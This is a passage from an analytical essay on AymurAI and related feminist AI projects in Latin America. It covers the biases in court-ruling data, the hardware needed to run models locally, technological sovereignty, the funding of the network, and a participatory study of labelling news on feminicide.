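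### The team's study of its own work

Ciolfi Felice, Feldfeber and their co-authors described AymurAI's development in *Doing the Feminist Work in AI* (2025), which won a Best Paper award at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They used collaborative autoethnography, in which members of a group study their own experience together and relate it to wider social conditions. According to the abstract on AymurAI's project site, they used this method to "make visible the feminist labor involved" in building the tool, drawing on Latin American feminist thought.

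Payberah, in *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, says this hidden work includes care, building trust, emotional labour and collaboration across disciplines. A model page or accuracy scores would show almost none of it. Payberah concludes from this paper and two others that feminist AI depends more on how people do the work, and who is accountable for it, than on particular tools or principles. The authors similarly describe their own approach as "practice-based".

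The method is good for learning what the work was like, because the people who did it know things an outside evaluator would miss. It is a poor way to find out whether AymurAI helps anyone else, since the authors are judging their own project and court staff or victims may see it differently. If feminist AI is defined by its process, a team can meet the definition by treating its workers well and consulting its users, yet still produce a model that misses half the mentions of gender. The award recognised a contribution to feminist and decolonial approaches to AI, so it isn't evidence of the tool's accuracy or its effect on violence.

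### What court rulings leave out

Even a complete and accurate dataset of rulings would give a distorted picture of gender-based violence, because most of it may never reach a judge. Vergara says that women in the region rarely file charges, because many distrust the courts, find it hard to think of themselves as victims or have had little chance to learn about such violence. The dataset therefore has a selection bias, meaning that its cases differ systematically from those outside it.

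Suppose that 10,000 women in a city suffer violence in a year, that they report physical violence more often than psychological or economic violence, and that reports of physical violence more often lead to a ruling.

| Type of violence | Women affected | Reports | Rulings | Share of all violence | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 4,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 40% | 86% |
| Psychological or economic | 6,000 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 14% |

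The dataset contains 7% of the women. Physical violence makes up 86% of it, although most of the women suffered other kinds of violence. A government that used these rulings to plan its services would prepare for the wrong mix of cases.

Trends can mislead too. Suppose that both kinds of violence fall by 10% the next year, while women gain confidence in the courts and report 40% of physical violence instead of 30%. If everything else stays the same, the dataset will show a 16% rise in rulings, from 700 to 810, even though violence fell. This is a particular problem for AymurAI because its team hopes that open data will lead more women to report.

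The data are much better suited to studying the courts. They could show, for example, how often judges suspend proceedings, or whether they treat threats by former partners differently from threats by strangers. Surveys of a random sample of women would give a better estimate of how common the violence is, although some women won't disclose it to an interviewer either.

Feldfeber also wants to use the data to answer people who say that gender-based violence doesn't exist and that the reports are false. Rulings can refute the first claim by showing that judges found violence in many cases, but they can't establish how many reports are false, because many never lead to a ruling.

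### Can the data help to prevent feminicide?

The A+ Alliance calls AymurAI a first step towards machine learning systems that identify patterns leading to feminicide, though AymurAI itself makes no forecasts about anyone. Vergara hopes that the statistics will one day reveal life-threatening situations before the violence occurs. Feldfeber told SciDev.Net that there is plenty of data on feminicides, but that "we need to know what happens before" they occur.

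Answering that would take another project with more data. A 2025 ruling about threats can't record a killing in 2027, so someone would have to connect the two cases. The public dataset leaves out the names needed to do that, but a court or a ministry with access to the original files could do it under strict confidentiality.

Researchers would also need to compare the cases that ended in a killing with those that didn't, because a feature of most killings can look like a strong warning sign even when it is about as common in the other cases. Suppose 7,500 of 10,000 rulings involved threats, and a feminicide later followed ten of the 10,000, including eight with threats. The rate of killing would be about 11 per 10,000 rulings with threats and 8 per 10,000 without. With so few deaths, that difference could easily be chance.

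If researchers did find a reliable pattern, a government could use it to improve protection for everyone in a certain situation, such as women whose former partners have broken a restraining order. It could also calculate a risk score for each woman or each accused man, which would bring back many of the problems of the Salta system. Feldfeber speaks of better policies and better interventions by activists, which suggests she has the first use in mind, but open data allows both.

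Neither Feldfeber nor the project's funders cite a law, policy or reporting rate that has changed because of AymurAI. Paris Peace Forum's *AymurAI* (2025) lists shaping policy as a long-term goal. Feldfeber told SciDev.Net that the program "does not solve violence" but helps to make it visible. The team also plans to add audio transcription, which could spare victims from testifying repeatedly and so help them more directly than statistics do.

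The best-documented change is in court administration, where the Buenos Aires judiciary now gives staff the tool and instructions for using it. It is still unclear whether this has led to more published rulings or better data. In 2024 the team planned to observe and interview staff in Courts No. 10 and No. 14 to see how AymurAI was changing their relationship with open data. The Ministerio Público Tutelar also ordered the head of its pilot office to report on the results after the three-month pilot.

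## Can small, locally run tools replace large AI systems?

Feldfeber wants public bodies to run AI on their own machines, and she thinks this takes less equipment than they fear. For a narrow job such as anonymising court rulings, she is right. But small tools can't replace the largest systems in scientific research, and someone has to pay to maintain even a free local tool.

### Her proposals for governments

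Feldfeber is in effect arguing for technological sovereignty. She told the Open Knowledge Foundation that DataGénero works with judiciaries on systems that process data locally, so that companies don't get sensitive information. She also told Vergara that AI should not create "a dependency that we cannot respond to". For example, if a court's archive works only with one company's software, the court has to pay whatever that company charges.

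Feldfeber thinks tools for transparency should be free, because if people want governments to be more open, "we cannot charge them for the tools that allow them to be transparent". According to Feldfeber, some companies in Central America charge a lot for licences to an analysis system, and DataGénero offered a free alternative. Her principle is a little too strong, since governments pay for plenty of things that make them more open, including the staff who answer information requests. But a free licence removes cost as an excuse, and it lets a small court try a program without first finding a budget for it.

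The court still needs machines and people who can fix them, so Feldfeber calls on states to invest in their own infrastructure and trained technical teams. She accepts that others may copy DataGénero's work without giving credit, and prefers that to governments relying on companies.

She also wants regional regulation, written with academia and civil society, but she didn't tell the foundation what the rules should say. Acting together would give Latin American countries more bargaining power than the province of Salta had with Microsoft. A good first rule would require governments to publish a technical report before they use a predictive system on people, which Salta never did.

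Feldfeber proposes "critical literacy" for the public. She says some people fear AI because they don't understand what it can do, while others believe everything they see online. She would teach basic privacy, how to recognise false material and how to read an app's terms and conditions. She would also like to build a website explaining in simple language what people accept when they use Instagram or WhatsApp. This would mostly help people who can choose whether to use an app. A parent whose child's school organises everything on WhatsApp will probably accept the terms anyway, so literacy can't replace regulation.

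Other members of the feminist AI network already teach something similar. According to A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI*, a summary of the network's work from 2021 to 2024, the team behind the bias-testing tool E.D.I.A. is training 500 Argentine secondary-school teachers to use it in class.

### What can two graphics cards run?

Feldfeber said the idea that AI needs unattainable infrastructure had frightened her team, but that "with two graphics cards you can run useful models". Arithmetic supports her. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and a computer normally has to hold them all in memory while the model runs. They take up the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers usually use two or four bytes, but they can compress a parameter to half a byte with some loss of accuracy.

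The table assumes cards with 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, as on a high-end consumer card. Its largest model is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. The Next Web reported the model's release in October 2026, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. "Open weights" means that anyone can download a model's parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory | Cards needed |
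|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, the base of AymurAI's extraction model | 110 million | 4 | 0.44 GB | 1 or none |
| Mid-sized model | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 6 |
| Mid-sized model, compressed | 70 billion | 0.5 | 35 GB | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 21 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 84 |

A language model also needs memory for the document it is processing. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, each token (a word or part of a word) takes about 0.33 megabytes, so a ruling of 30,000 tokens takes about 10 GB. The compressed model takes another 35 GB, so two cards with a combined 48 GB can process only one ruling of that length at a time.

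One court could manage the wait. If each ruling took two minutes, the two cards could process 240 in an eight-hour day. A national judiciary would need more cards, but it could add them as demand grew.

AymurAI needs much less than this because, as KTH points out, it doesn't use large language models. An ordinary office computer could run a model of BETO's size without a graphics card. Even compressed, the trillion-parameter model would need at least seven data-centre cards with 80 GB each, and a machine with eight of them can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A national ministry could afford one, but a court in a small town probably couldn't.

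### Is a small model good enough?

A model that fits in a computer's memory may still perform poorly. AymurAI's extraction model already finds nearly all names, so a larger model could add little there. But it misses about two fifths of the passages on gender-based violence. A large language model might do better on those because a clerk could give it the court's glossary and ask it to apply the definitions. DataGénero's published scores cover only its own model, so they don't show how much better a larger one would do.

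Anonymising a ruling with a large language model also adds a risk, because a model that writes out a new version might change a date or leave out a sentence. AymurAI's model instead labels words already in the ruling. A developer can reduce the risk by asking the large model only for a list of passages to replace and having an ordinary program replace them.

A court could settle the question by comparing AymurAI with a compressed mid-sized model run on the court's own graphics cards and with a large commercial model, using the same documents for all three. It should use invented rulings so that no victim's details reach the commercial provider. It should also report errors for each field separately, because an average could hide that a model is excellent on dates but poor at recognising violence.

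A single large model can also handle many tasks and legal systems. AymurAI was trained on hand-tagged rulings from one Argentine court, and a Chilean court might have to repeat much of that tagging. With a general model, a clerk could try new instructions in an afternoon, although the court would still need tagged rulings to check the results.

Feldfeber can accept this, because her argument is mainly about who controls the model, not its size. Other feminist projects in the region are already using larger models or planning to. Vergara reported in 2024 that Datos Contra el Feminicidio, a project that helps activists record feminicides, was working towards using large language models to analyse press coverage. The A+ Alliance describes SOF+IA, the Chilean chatbot for people facing digital violence, as generative AI.

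### Does it matter if the model is foreign?

Open weights make a purely local approach harder to justify. A judiciary that downloads a strong foreign model and runs it on its own server gets most of the benefits of a large system without sending its data elsewhere. This fully answers Feldfeber's worry about where the data go, if the judiciary keeps the server secure.

Running a downloaded model locally only partly addresses Feldfeber's worry about dependence. The company that made the model can't switch off a copy that a court has downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions or put stricter terms on them. It may also keep its training data secret, in which case the court can measure a bias but can't trace its source. A court with good technical staff could train the model further on local rulings, which would correct some errors.

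AymurAI isn't entirely home-grown either. Researchers at the University of Chile made BETO using a design Google had published, and Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the graphics cards used for AI. I would therefore treat technological sovereignty as a matter of degree. A court that can keep working after its supplier leaves has most of what Feldfeber is asking for, wherever the model came from.

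### Who pays for free tools?

Money is a more serious difficulty. Almost all the network's early funding came from one organisation, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). TEC, the Costa Rican university that managed the money, puts the total at two million Canadian dollars. If all of it had gone to the 18 projects that the A+ Alliance lists, they would have received an average of about 111,000 dollars each. The real average was lower, because the budget also covered the alliance and its regional hubs.

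The payment process also caused problems. *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI*, by Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues, describes it from the fund manager's side. Each project received half its money at the start and half after finishing. TEC had to submit a financial report every year before the IDRC would send the next instalment, and approval took about three months, or much longer in the second year. TEC budgeted in Costa Rican colones, received Canadian dollars and paid mostly in US dollars, so staff had to redo the reports several times as the exchange-rate rules changed.

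The university's leadership also changed three times in two years, and the team managing the project left after the second change. Near the end, the IDRC said it would pay the last 15% of the budget, about 300,000 of the two million Canadian dollars, only after approving the final report. TEC had to take out a loan to cover that amount. Estrada and colleagues recommend keeping a reserve of at least 10% for such delays.

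The paper, prototype and pilot stages took six months each, so a team could go from an idea to a working pilot in a year and a half. It then had to find new funding just as courts or schools were starting to rely on its tool. AymurAI got new funding from the McGovern Foundation in the United States, and E.D.I.A. won an award from Mozilla, which is also American. These projects therefore rely partly on foreign donors to stay independent of foreign technology companies. If a donor leaves, the court keeps its data, which is an advantage, but there may be nobody to fix the software.

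Staff are scarce as well. Feldfeber said in 2025 that AymurAI had five developers and some testers. Patricia Peña, who leads SOF+IA, told Vergara that her team had at most five people and that women programmers were hard to find in Chile.

Feldfeber proposes public investment, which is a good answer if governments act on it. AymurAI's code is open, so a judiciary could hire its own maintainer or pay DataGénero for support. A support contract would be compatible with her view that the tool itself should be free. An unpaid agreement like the one with the Ministerio Público Tutelar suits a trial but won't cover the salaries of five developers.

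### What if the public body is the problem?

Local control can also leave power with a biased institution. Feldfeber says officials in Salta mistook the pregnancy algorithm for a "magic bullet" because they didn't understand how it worked. This is probably too generous, since the programme continued for more than a year after LIAA publicly explained its errors. A ministry with skilled staff and its own server could have built the same model without Microsoft, and with less outside attention.

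Courts could misuse local tools in ways that are harder to detect. For example, a court could anonymise all its rulings but publish only the convictions. The public data would then make the court look much tougher on violence than it is, and no outsider could tell from the dataset alone.

Feldfeber's proposals offer some protection, since open code lets outsiders inspect the program and involving civil society in writing the rules would give critics a say before a system starts. But neither measure shows which rulings a court has held back. Running the system on a company's cloud wouldn't solve this problem either, because the court would still choose what to publish. A regional rule could address it by requiring courts to publish the number of rulings they issue and letting an independent body check a random sample.

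### Can AI help with hunger and climate change?

Feldfeber's criticism of technological solutionism goes well beyond courts. She told the Open Knowledge Foundation that technology can be "a great ally", but that there is "no evidence" that more of it makes humanity better off. She called it ridiculous to think that more AI would solve climate change or hunger in the Global South.

The claim about evidence is wrong if she means technology in general, because vaccines and artificial fertiliser have saved enormous numbers of lives. AI has also begun to contribute to medicine and science. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had started a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*). Approval could still take three or four years. The same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes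 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which a court's two graphics cards could not have done.

Her argument is stronger on hunger. The world already grows enough food for everyone, and people go hungry mainly because of poverty and war. AI can help breed hardier crops or forecast a drought, but it can't make a government send grain to the people who need it. Climate change is similar, except that technology matters more. AI might find a better battery material, which would make it cheaper to stop burning coal, but governments and companies would still have to close the power stations.

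So AI could contribute a lot to both problems without solving either. Whether people in poorer countries benefit depends largely on who owns the results and what they charge. Scientific progress doesn't resolve that part of Feldfeber's criticism, and neither do small local tools. A public hospital in Salta that wanted rentosertib would still need an affordable price even if it had its own server.

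### What else has the network built?

AymurAI's success might have depended on one helpful court, but the A+ Alliance's summary shows that the network tried Feldfeber's approach more widely. The summary lists nine stand-alone papers, four projects that went on to plan a prototype and five that reached a pilot. TEC counts the prototype and pilot projects among the nine papers, but the A+ Alliance gives 18 separate titles. According to TEC, the network chose its projects from 51 applications from 17 countries.

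Ten of the 18 projects came from Latin America. The four papers include one on gender and irregularities in public procurement in Ecuador and one on a labelled set of texts about work-related diseases in Chile. Three projects planned prototypes, including La Independiente in Mexico, which deals with online piecework for AI companies. AymurAI, E.D.I.A. and SOF+IA reached the pilot stage. These three do very different jobs, so the projects share a way of working more than they share software.

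The A+ Alliance reports that UNESCO used AymurAI as a case study in its AI toolkit for judges. SafeHER, a Philippine pilot of a safety app for women on Manila's public transport, ran simulations with local police, and De La Salle University planned to adopt the app for its female students. These are signs of institutional interest, but they don't show whether the tools made anyone safer.

The Latin American network continued after the grant ended in 2024. Paola Ricaurte Quijano wrote the final report on its activities. The state university's programme (UERJ, 2025) for the network's October 2025 meeting in Rio de Janeiro lists her as a speaker on the hub's challenges and possibilities. The grant's Canadian funder, the IDRC, went on to support IT for Change's *inclusive AI Research Network* (2026), which invited applications for feminist AI prototypes in South and Southeast Asia.

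### Labelling news about feminicide

In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) applied similar principles to another task. They asked activists, journalists and researchers to label news reports about feminicide for harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as explaining the wider problem of violence against women. Feldfeber isn't an author of the study, but it builds on the paper about AymurAI that she co-wrote.

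Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part. The first workshop had 50 participants and used three languages. Small groups read one to three articles, labelled them and discussed the labels, which the organisers had drafted in English and translated.

The translation caused problems immediately because "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, became the Spanish "crimen pasional", a phrase people have long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime. The organisers therefore dropped the plan for a single set of labels and held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and in English, with 14.

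The Spanish-speaking groups, who mostly came from Latin America, agreed on labels that suited their region. Gao and colleagues call this a "tactical consensus", meaning an agreement good enough for a particular purpose and place. The English-speaking participants, who lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree. This supports Feldfeber's view that AI should fit its context, but it also suggests that a shared language isn't always enough.

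Pay was also a problem. The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received 60 US dollars, or 100 if they led a group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled articles on their own, averaging about 15 each. They received 40 dollars, plus 50 to 150 more if they completed at least five articles. Someone who labelled one article earned 40 dollars, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most 190, or about three dollars per article. The organisers chose this system because they didn't want to reward only productivity, but it paid the most active people least for each article. Some payments also arrived late, and researchers had to advance money themselves.

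Gao and colleagues say that this process might take months for a task they could have outsourced and finished in a week. But participants added labels the organisers had missed, including one for passive sentences that hide who committed the crime. All respondents to the feedback survey agreed that they had learned something relevant to their work, though they had volunteered for the project. Nobody compared a model trained on the participants' labels with one trained on ordinary paid labelling, so it is unclear whether the extra months would produce better AI.

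Not all the participants wanted an AI tool in the end. Some feared that it would make news stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that preparing the data would teach people enough about news coverage that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary".
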